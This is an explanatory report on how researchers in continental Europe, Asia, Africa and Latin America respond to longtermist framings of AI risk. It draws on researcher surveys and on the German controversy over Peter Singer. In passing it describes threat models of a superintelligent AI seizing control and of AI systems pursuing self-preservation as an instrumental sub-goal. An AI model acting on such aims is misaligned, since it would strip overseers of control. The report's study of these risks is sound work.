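# How researchers in continental Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America have received effective-altruist and longtermist framings of AI risk

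## What are the effective-altruist and longtermist framings of AI risk?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun around 2010, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go better should be one of people's main moral priorities; strong longtermism holds that it is the overriding one. Effective altruists, longtermists and the rationalist community, a network around the web forum LessWrong, funded much of the early work on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, taught many of the people who did it, and supplied the usual reasons for thinking it urgent. Most of them worked in Oxford, London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Researchers elsewhere therefore often encountered the problem through a particular framing, meaning the reasons and vocabulary used to present it. Many people have opinions,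 but few have data, on whether that framing attracts or repels researchers in continental Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America.

### How three communities came to AI

Effective altruists first focused on global poverty. *How old is the effective altruism movement?* notes that this was the only cause of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, when its first thirty people joined in November 2009. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2019) dates the movement's name to 3 December 2011, when he and sixteen others chose it while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism. Global poverty was still the most popular cause among the 813 self-described members who answered the movement's first survey in 2014, according to the online chronicle *history of effective altruism*. Two works of philosophy then turned many effective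 altruists to other causes: Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, on the importance of shaping the far future, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of machines far more capable than people.

Philanthropic funding shifted toward AI safety at about the same time. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) traces this shift using documents and interviews conducted in the Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation concerned about advanced AI, even though he agreed with many of its more controversial views. He had changed his mind by 2015, after Bostrom's book and an open letter persuaded him that no established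 academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the matter than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. Between 2016 and 2023 Open Philanthropy, the foundation Karnofsky led, directed more than $270 million to AI research with a safety focus.

The rationalists, by contrast, started with AI and came to charity later. MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to prepare for a "technological singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher at MIRI, later built a community concerned with clear thinking and good decisions. In December 2010 a member of its forum, LessWrong, ran an essay contest there on what was soon called effective altruism. In 2013 staff from MIRI and GiveWell attended the same seven-day summit in the Bay Area.

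The idea of longtermism gave these groups a common rationale. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, contrast it with ordinary long-range planning about climate or poverty, which looks decades or perhaps a century ahead. Longtermists consider thousands or millions of years. Their central concept is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, includes in this category an AI takeover in which the AI keeps some humans alive, much as humans have done with giant pandas.

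### The argument, premise by premise

*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the plainest statement of the longtermist case. The argument uses AI as its example and has four premises.

1. Future people count equally. On this view it makes no moral difference when a benefit or a harm occurs. Greaves and colleagues imagine a choice between saving one person from torture ten years from now and two people from torture a hundred years from now, and take it as clear that one should save the two. They allow that a pound today is worth more than a pound later, because people expect to be richer by then, but they deny that the same holds for pain.

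2. There may be very many of them. Suppose humanity has just a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting the billion years for which the Earth may stay habitable, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the full span would hold 10¹⁷ people, and a thousandth of that is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion.

3. AI could end or ruin their prospects. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, describe two routes. In one, a superintelligent system seizes control in pursuit of its own aims; in the other, an authoritarian leader uses such a system to make a regime permanent. What matters in both is permanence. The philosophers' image for it is a golf ball blown about a windy green: it rolls back and forth until it drops into a hole, and there it stays. Software does not age and copies itself easily, so a world under its control could be a hole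 of that kind.

4. People alive now can lower that chance. The usual means are technical research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, and policy work to keep countries and companies cooperating.

Using the premises to decide where to donate also requires a rule for acting under uncertainty and some further views about value. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead holds that it is important that people exist in the future, that each further period of flourishing does not add less value than the one before, that we should not discount future benefits, and that we should maximise expected value even in one-off gambles with low odds and enormous stakes. Beckstead concludes that reducing existential risk is probably the most urgent global priority, ahead of the most cost-effective health programmes in poor countries. Someone who accepts all four premises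 but rejects maximising expected value in such gambles can still give the money to the health programmes.

Longtermists also disagree about what their view implies. Bostrom suggested that anyone pursuing the impartial good should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a Forethought essay, argues against that rule. Suppose a world government would cut this century's extinction risk from 1 per cent to zero but make all later civilisation 5 per cent worse by entrenching authoritarian control. Bostrom's rule favours the government, although the expected loss is larger than the gain. The essay therefore gives weight both to survival and to the values, institutions and distribution of power that AI might fix in place.

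### How a tiny probability outweighs a large benefit

Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3. The longtermist calculation applies the same method to a donation, but counts lives instead of pounds.

Greaves and MacAskill start from a 0.1 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction within a century. They consider this very cautious because the median estimate in a survey of 352 leading AI researchers was 5 per cent. They then estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1 per cent of those catastrophes, reducing the risk by one chance in 100,000. Assuming 100 trillion future people, that would save a billion lives in expectation, or one life per dollar. They compare this with insecticide-treated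 bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, so on these numbers AI safety spending does 4,000 times as much good per dollar.

The figure of 100 trillion is the smallest of their three estimates, and it assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. Assigning a one-in-a-billion probability to people settling the solar system is enough to raise the estimate to 10¹⁸. Their main estimate, 10²⁴, also allows for digital minds and settlement of the galaxy. In the table below, the lives per $100 for these three estimates are their figures. The row for people alive today and the last column are added here using the same arithmetic.

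| People counted | Expected lives saved per $100 on AI safety | Cut in risk at which $1 billion merely equals bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (alive today) | 0.008 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 100 | 1 in 400 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 1 in 4 trillion |
| 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 1 in 4 quintillion |

The top row shows that the result depends on counting future people. If only people alive today count and everything else stays the same, bednets beat spending on AI risk by about three to one, though AI would come out ahead if the risk of catastrophe were 5 per cent. When future people are included, the billion dollars spent on AI could be thousands of times less effective than Greaves and MacAskill suppose and still match bednets. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports the figures for AI, but argue that the conclusion holds even if those figures are very wrong.

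Bostrom's own version is more extreme. In 2013 he valued a cut in existential risk of "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" at a hundred billion times a billion human lives. The historian Roland Wenzlhuemer quotes that sentence in *Dreaming in millennia*, a June 2026 essay that opens with a donor who must choose between mosquito nets and AI safety, and he ends by calling the result morally absurd. Greaves and MacAskill, who defend longtermism, themselves count the charge of fanaticism, of chasing tiny chances of vast payoffs, among the most pressing objections to their view.

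### Four parts of one package

A researcher may hear all this from an enthusiastic visitor, perhaps at a free weekend course that ends with a grant application. The visitor is offering several things at once, and the researcher can accept some and reject others more easily than enthusiasts or critics tend to suggest.

These framings include an empirical claim that advanced AI may escape human control or otherwise cause a catastrophe. The claim is about machines, companies and governments, so the relevant evidence comes from computer science and politics, not moral philosophy.

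People usually associate effective altruism and longtermism with utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone equally. Its best-known rival is deontology, a family of theories on which some duties and rights hold even when breaking them would have better results. MacAskill denies that effective altruism needs utilitarianism. He defines it as the project of working out how to do the most good with given resources and then acting on the answer, which he says is consistent with any moral view. In *Effective altruism*, MacAskill and Pummer define it as trying to do the most good without violating moral constraints. Strong longtermists also try to accommodate deontologists. In *Summary*, a digest of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, Thornley writes that people should act when the effects are much better than those of any alternative,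 the personal sacrifice is comparatively small, and the act breaks no serious moral constraint. According to this argument, donating to AI safety meets all three conditions.

Formally, one can be a longtermist without being a utilitarian. But Greaves and MacAskill use a total-utilitarian measure of value to get their numbers and relax it only afterwards, so a reader who sees the numbers first will reasonably take them for utilitarian calculations. Members' convictions make the distinction even less clear. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 people in the movement, 56.5 per cent thought of effective altruism as a moral duty or obligation and 37.7 per cent as an opportunity. MacAskill, who reports the survey, warns that the sample was not random. Giving What We Can had tried both words on potential donors and found "opportunity" much more persuasive. That evidence is anecdotal, but it is an early sign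 that organisers knew a framing could attract people or put them off.

Utilitarian thinking can also be divided into two parts. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone, however distant, and instrumental harm is the acceptance of harming some people to help more. The calculation above requires an extraordinary degree of impartial beneficence, extended over millions of years, but no instrumental harm, unless failing to spend the money on bednets counts as harm.

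Effective altruists rank causes by how much good extra work on each would do, a method they call cause prioritization. Taillandier and colleagues describe the usual criteria as importance (the scale of the problem), tractability (whether anyone can do something about it) and neglectedness (how little others are already doing). Open Philanthropy and GiveWell rated AI safety extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and reasonable on tractability. Someone who starts from different facts can use the same method and get a different answer. Some groups also narrow the method's scope in what they call local priorities research. They ask which problems to work on, or which careers to choose, to do the most good within or from a particular country.

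Effective altruism is also a community with its own funding and customs. Drawing on the movement's surveys, Taillandier and colleagues describe effective altruists as mostly male, white, non-religious, left of centre, aged 25 to 34, and living in the United States or Britain. About 46 per cent were vegan, and a fifth had attended one of the world's top twenty universities. They meet at annual conferences and on forums, and some share houses. Much of their effort goes into field-building, which means running courses, camps, fellowships and groups that bring people into AI safety work. A student in Nairobi or Warsaw may meet members of this community well before encountering any premise about future generations.

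In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) treat as a caricature the idea that effective altruism and longtermism motivate everyone who worries about losing control of AI. They write that good and bad ideas can be "knotted together" in one person or movement without depending on each other. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a broad concept that most people can accept and the particular conceptions that different groups form of it. AI safety is such a concept, and the longtermist version is one conception of it.

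Two of Taillandier and colleagues' interviewees responded to some parts of these framings but not others. A computer science graduate student at first rejected the arguments about AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. Population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with the value of future lives, persuaded him to work on AI safety when the technical arguments had not. A computer science professor described AI safety as something a better person might spend more time on, but he stayed away because he expected to lose his funding and with it the means to support his students.

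"Reception" therefore means something different for each part. For the empirical claim, it is a belief, which a survey can measure by asking for a probability. For the ethics, it is agreement with a principle, which psychologists try to measure with questionnaires and moral dilemmas. For the ranking method, it is whether local groups use it and whether AI stays at the top of the list when they do. For the community, it is trust, which shows in whether people apply for its fellowships, take its grants and openly affiliate with it. Willingness to work on the problem is separate, and as the professor's case shows, salaries and career prospects can determine it regardless of what someone believes. A high score on one of these measures is weak evidence about the others.

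### Which researchers, and why "non-Western" is a poor name for them

This report covers the reactions of people who build or study AI in continental Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. They are machine-learning researchers, philosophers and social scientists who write about AI, and the students and organisers who run local groups. Much of the available evidence about researchers is only indirect, because it comes from other people, such as the general public or university students answering psychologists' questions.

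"Non-Western" is a poor label for these four regions. Germany and France are Western, though their philosophers have their own disagreements with utilitarianism, and universities in Buenos Aires and São Paulo have taught European philosophy for generations. Incomes also differ. Japan is rich, while India and Kenya are among the low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), those below the World Bank's high-income threshold of national income per person. A comparison of malaria nets with AI research may sound different where malaria is a local disease. Language divides the countries along other lines, since many Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian scientists trained in English and many French and Brazilian ones did not. Some researchers move between regions, for example by taking a doctorate in California and returning to Beijing. Effective altruism has also spread, and MacAskill, writing in 2019, listed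 Hong Kong and Nairobi among the cities that had hosted its conferences. The four regions are all distant from the few places where the framing took shape, but that is a weak reason to expect their researchers to respond to it alike.

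## What do AI researchers in different regions think about existential risk?

Two large surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In one, about 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. In the other, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction or something about as bad. Both teams invited researchers worldwide to take part, but neither set out to compare regions, so most of their regional evidence is in appendices and sample descriptions.

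### The greatest worry

The 3 per cent comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London (UCL). The team emailed 99,516 researchers, chosen at random from those who wrote 43,325 AI papers that appeared on the preprint repository arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey was in English and unpaid, ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and produced 4,260 usable responses. The team gives a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that matches the number of people who started the survey. About 4 per cent of those who received the email gave usable responses.

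One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three per answer. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and job losses (7.1). Roughly 126 people, or 3.4 per cent, named existential risk.

That figure depends on how the coders defined their categories. They counted worries about "alignment and control", meaning whether AI will do what people want, separately (4.0 per cent), and did the same for advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0). With the original figure, the five categories come to at most 12 per cent, since one answer could fall under several. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, points to the larger group worried about control and suggests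 that the language of existential risk has grown from a "niche, Silicon Valley ideology" into something more mainstream. The UCL team did not test whether that had happened equally everywhere.

Its sample was fairly international. Of the 3,765 people who named the country where they worked, 25 per cent named the United States, 11 per cent the United Kingdom and 8 per cent China. Twenty-nine per cent of respondents lived in the European Union. The sample included 714 people in 47 low- and middle-income countries, but 60 per cent of them were in China or India, leaving an average of about six respondents in each of the other 45.

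The paper does not break down the existential-risk answers by country. O'Donovan and colleagues compared worries by gender, type of employer and several attitudes, and found that researchers in the UK did not differ markedly from others on any major issue. A regional breakdown would have meant little anyway, because if the 126 people were spread like the rest of the sample, about ten of them worked in China and about 21 in all low- and middle-income countries, including China.

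Of the respondents who agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, 5 per cent mentioned existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not agree. About half the sample (51 per cent) agreed, though the survey did not define AGI. Most respondents were positive about AI overall, and only 9 per cent thought its risks outweighed its benefits. But they thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits, according to *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation.

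### The odds of extinction

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked AI researchers for numerical estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022, offering $50 and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It received replies from 2,778 people, 15 per cent of those with working addresses.

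Almost every respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly all also answered a fourth question about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| What respondents estimated the chance of | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
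| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The 5 per cent is a rough figure. The outcome in the second question is one way the outcome in the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that wording affects answers. They cite an extreme case from another study, in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of some rare events. Still, the median has been steady. The first survey in this series, in 2016, also produced 5 per cent, the figure Greaves and MacAskill cite in their case for strong longtermism.

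An appendix compares respondents by where they took their undergraduate degree. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was 10 per cent among those who had studied in Asia and 5 per cent among those who had studied in North America or Europe. On the fourth question, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in every group. But people who had studied in Asia gave a median of 15 per cent to an extremely *good* outcome, compared with 10 per cent for the others, and they expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier. They seem to have been both more hopeful about the technology and more afraid of it.

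This is the best regional comparison that either survey offers, but it has a serious limitation, because it counts a researcher who took a first degree in Delhi and now works in California as Asian. The appendix also has no separate figures for Africa or Latin America. Uneven participation is less of a problem. The journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues), found that most groups responded at similar rates, though people who had studied in Asia responded at 84 per cent of the usual rate. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Grace infers that a fully representative sample would have given slightly higher estimates of risk.

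People educated in Asia gave estimates of extinction risk at least as high as those from people educated in North America. This is evidence against the idea that researchers take extinction seriously mainly because of exposure to Bay Area and Oxford circles, but it is weak because many of those educated in Asia may have moved.

### How both results can be true

A researcher who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance can still name misinformation as their main worry if they think widespread misinformation is nearly certain. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey answered in much the same way. When Grace and colleagues showed about half of them eleven troubling scenarios, the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Misinformation also ranked near the top of the UCL list, so the two surveys roughly agree on what worries researchers.

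The gap between 5 per cent and 3 per cent may also hint at how researchers weigh outcomes. A person who put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and counted trillions of future people equally with those alive now would find it hard to rank anything else first. Very few of the UCL respondents ranked extinction first, perhaps because most researchers do not make this longtermist calculation or have never come across it. But the gap is a poor measure of whether researchers accept longtermist ethics, because the UCL team did not ask for probabilities and the word "worries" invites people to write about what bothers them this year.

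It is also somewhat unclear what researchers mean by a stated probability. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a "probabilistic dialect" among AI researchers, in which a 10 per cent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Outsiders hear it as a safety alarm, because almost nobody would board a plane with those odds. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers to forecast extinction treats them as having privileged access to the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of describing the danger. Grace replies that the UCL survey has a lower response rate and reports no effort to reduce or measure bias in who responded. She concedes, though, that "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is a broad phrase, and that many respondents may have meant something short of literal extinction.

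### A respondent who regretted it

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that the survey "emphasizes baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism, and that it leaves unclear what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist. He adds that such vague notions distract from more urgent problems happening now.

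Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part for similar reasons. He objected that respondents had to assume, for some questions, that somebody will build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher accepts. Some researchers also suggested that the effective altruism movement had shaped the survey's questions, because AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds.

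Grace answered that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that this question should have "at least one survey", though not to the exclusion of other topics. She said the charge about effective altruism was "probably hard to head off", and pointed out that she had written at length on the arguments against expecting extinction. In the later FAQ, she adds that half the respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction, and that about 95 per cent of those who answered anything reached the end. She also reports that people who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 per cent median as everyone else.

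These facts are fairly good evidence against the suspicion that worried people or friendly funders inflated the number. They are a weaker answer to van Erven, who complains that the number means little when nobody has said how the catastrophe would happen. One of the three extinction questions specifies a cause, loss of control, but gives no further detail. Van Erven's quoted objections are about evidence and distraction, not future generations or utilitarian ethics. They are also one person's view, and an American professor shared much of it, so they are not good evidence of a typically European reaction.

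### Do sceptics know the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, plus some doctoral students and personal contacts. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety.

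Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, or knew only the name. Only 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well. (Field's abstract says that only 21 per cent had *heard* of it, but the detailed results contradict this.) A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. Even so, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent thought people generally overstate those risks.

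Respondents who knew AI safety concepts tended to worry more. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. If so, introductory courses in cities such as Warsaw or Nairobi could reduce it, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that people overstate the risks was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. And the safety researchers in the sample, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship in Cambridge, both knew the concepts and were worried, so they could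 account for part of the link.

Field also ran a small test of framing, in which each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages: a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. None of the passages changed opinions much, although Russell's was received best. Only 87 people remained by that stage, so each passage had about 22 readers, too few to detect a modest effect. None of the passages was a longtermist text, and Field reports nothing about participants' countries. Field also mentions Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with about 100 AI experts, in which machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field to philosophical material.

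### Reports of scepticism in China, Germany and Britain

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) comes closest to describing national attitudes. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, mostly from leading AI companies and universities. The interviews were about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design successively better AI systems until the process no longer needs people. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

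A few participants compared countries. A professor from China told the interviewers that people on the social network Weibo think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented" and mainly want to make money. Participants familiar with Germany and the United Kingdom described similar doubts, and one doctoral student contrasted them with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset". Field and colleagues call these international perspectives speculative because they have so little data. The remarks are a handful of people's impressions of others, and surveys of Chinese scholars are a better guide to China than one professor's experience on Weibo. People who doubt an intelligence explosion may also still worry about existential risk, since slower progress could lead to catastrophe too.

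Britain is on the list even though the longtermist framing took shape partly in Oxford and London, so distance alone does not easily explain the pattern. The same interviews suggest that where people work may also explain it. Researchers at the leading companies said they discussed these scenarios often and that their superiors encouraged it. One participant said that people who raise them in universities risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another mentioned a fear of losing funding. All five labs that the study counts as leading belong to American firms. Researchers in Munich or Beijing are therefore more likely to work elsewhere, and 25 interviews cannot separate the effect of country from that of employer.

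The big surveys show no divide between universities and industry. Karanam found the same share of researchers worried about existential risk in both, and Grace and colleagues found the same median estimate of the risk, 5 per cent. That may be because "industry" includes thousands of people who have never worked at a leading lab.

### How old the answers are

Most of this evidence predates recent advances in AI. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey, sent out in October 2023, collectively expected AI to take about 22 years to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) noted that the UCL survey, conducted in mid-2024, came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The interviews are from the summer of 2025, so they don't reflect developments in 2026.

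Newer systems may have changed researchers' minds about extinction risk, though the AI Impacts surveys give some reason to doubt it. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, but the median estimates of extinction risk did not change. Grace ran another round in 2024 and described its results in the FAQ as "coming soon".

The most recent large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used a different question and a different group of respondents. In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 risks in three rounds, with the chance to read each other's anonymous reasoning and revise their ratings. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. Dangerous AI capabilities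 ranked highest, at 21.5 per cent. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far below extinction. The experts thus reported grave concern over a five-year horizon, with no appeal to distant generations. The main results pool all the experts' answers, however, so they do not show whether opinion differs by region.

### What nobody asked

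None of these studies measured whether a longtermist framing had made researchers more or less willing to engage with AI risk. They measured beliefs about danger, and sometimes how it ranks among other worries. Psychologists have asked members of the public in many countries about moral principles, but nobody asked these researchers such questions. The AI Impacts survey provides a little evidence on willingness to work on the problem. About 54 per cent of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

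The FAQ offers limited evidence on whether seeing existential-risk organisations on the survey invitation put researchers off responding. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with various combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford, MIRI, AI Impacts and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's former centre at Oxford. Every combination of logos drew a response rate of 8 to 9 per cent before reminders. Among the named affiliations, invitations naming only Oxford did especially well and those naming Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly, which Grace attributes to chance. She adds that this was not a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

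In 2024 Grace gave people who ignored the survey a quick way to explain why. Twelve of the tens of thousands did so. Two of them expected such research to lead to campaigns to slow AI progress and to attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems", and they ignored the survey partly to prevent this. She does not mention where they lived.

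## Why had utilitarian ethics already met resistance in Germany and France?

German-speaking universities went through a bitter public dispute over utilitarian ethics, as applied to disabled newborns, more than twenty years before effective altruism had a name. In France, a group of social scientists had been organising against utilitarianism since 1981. Longtermists often argue by summing well-being, so some European readers had already met this kind of reasoning and colleagues who objected to it. There is very little evidence on whether that history affects how they see AI risk today.

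### The dispute over Peter Singer

In *Practical Ethics*, the Australian utilitarian Peter Singer recommends that people on average incomes or above give a tenth of their income to reduce absolute poverty, the same share that members of Giving What We Can now pledge. In the book's chapter on euthanasia, he argues that the parents of a severely disabled newborn and their doctor should be able to end the child's life quickly and painlessly if they agree that it would be miserable or without even minimal satisfactions. His examples include anencephaly, in which a child has no prospect of consciousness, and very severe spina bifida. In some other cases, perhaps including Down's syndrome, he thinks parents should not have the main say if another family or the community is willing to raise the child.

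Singer based this on a general claim that belonging to the human species does not by itself make killing someone wrong. In his view, rationality, autonomy and self-awareness are what count, and newborns lack them. He applied similar reasoning to people who had permanently lost the ability to understand the choice between life and death and had never said what they wanted. New Compass' *Peter Singer and Eugenics*, a hostile essay, points out that many of his cases involve no physical suffering, and quotes his remark that his philosophy "treats infants as replaceable".

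Replaceability is the closest theoretical link to longtermism. If the right act produces the largest sum of well-being, and that sum includes people who don't exist yet, a later and happier child can make up for the loss of an earlier one. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI are based on the same sum, though their argument does not require killing anyone.

In June 1989 Singer was due to speak in Marburg at a symposium on biotechnology, ethics and mental disability. Lebenshilfe, the main German association for parents of intellectually disabled children, was one of the organisers, and it withdrew his invitation a day or two before his trip. In *Schirmherrschaft des Bundesministeriums für Jugend, Familie, Frauen und Gesundheit*, the Green member of parliament Schmidt (1989) still asked why a federal ministry had agreed to be the symposium's patron. She reminded the government that in 1939,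 fifty years earlier, officials had begun registering asylum patients to be killed. The organisers then cancelled the symposium, and the University of Dortmund dropped a separate lecture by Singer.

*A German Attack on Applied Ethics* (Singer, 1992) lists left-wing organisations, disability groups and some conservative believers in the sanctity of life among the protesters. Over the next two years they also targeted other people. They disrupted a course on *Practical Ethics* in Duisburg until the professor gave it up, and their threats forced a medical ethics conference to move from Bochum to Maastricht. In Hamburg they blew whistles to drown out the candidates for a chair in applied ethics. The International Wittgenstein Symposium in Austria had chosen applied ethics as its theme for 1991. The president of the society that organised it read Singer's book and called the protests "entirely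 justified". Local innkeepers reportedly said they would refuse to serve philosophers, and the society cancelled the meeting.

Singer answered his critics in print and, once the whistling stopped, in person at Saarbrücken. He said his views could not threaten anyone capable of wanting to go on living. He argued that the Nazis had let the state decide who was worthy of life, whereas he wanted to take power from the state and give it to parents. When a protester suggested that he lacked the Germans' experience of Nazism, Singer replied that his parents were Austrian-Jewish refugees and that three of his grandparents had died in Nazi camps. He also argued that anyone who thinks it is always wrong to judge a life not worth living must, to be consistent, use every medical technique to prolong every infant's life, however painful that life is.

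Most of this account comes from Singer himself, who was not a neutral observer. *Freedom of Speech and the Public Platform*, a reply to him, argues that visitors to a country should show some sensitivity to local concerns, and that a right to free expression does not include a right to regular use of public platforms. But the disruptions are not in doubt, and others reported them too. Mauron (1991), in *Academic Freedom in German-speaking Countries*, describes demonstrators in Zurich shouting Singer down in May 1991. He reprints a statement by the Swiss Society for Biomedical Ethics, whose committee condemned the demonstrators for breaching academic freedom and added that most Swiss ethicists did not accept Singer's views. The resistance therefore took at least two forms, public disruption and ordinary disagreement among professionals.

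*Silencing the singer*, a 1991 article in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, links the reaction to the trauma of National Socialism. That would help explain why it was concentrated in German-speaking countries. The book had also appeared in Italian, Spanish and Swedish, and Singer recalls nothing worse than lively discussion before the Duisburg course.

The protests also brought Singer readers. *Practical Ethics* sold more copies in German in the year after June 1989 than in the previous five years. Michael Schmidt-Salomon, spokesman for a German humanist foundation, distrusted Singer during the 1990s debate. He then read Singer's books and decided that the debate had rested on misunderstandings and malicious insinuations, as he explains in the Giordano Bruno Stiftung's *On the Debate Surrounding Peter Singer*. He later withdrew from giving a speech in Singer's honour because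 of a newspaper interview Singer had given. *Peter Singer disinvited from philosophy meeting in Germany for views on euthanasia* (2015), a June post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, reported another withdrawn invitation.

### German law on trading lives

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small plane, circled Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He landed safely. In response to the hijacking and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany's parliament passed an Aviation Security Act. From 2005 the Act allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop them. Six frequent flyers challenged the law in court.

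The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared the provision void, partly because the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons in disaster relief. The court also found that shooting down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground violates the passengers' dignity. The passengers are already helpless in the hands of the hijackers, and a state that shoots them down treats them as "mere objects" of its rescue operation and denies the value that every human being has.

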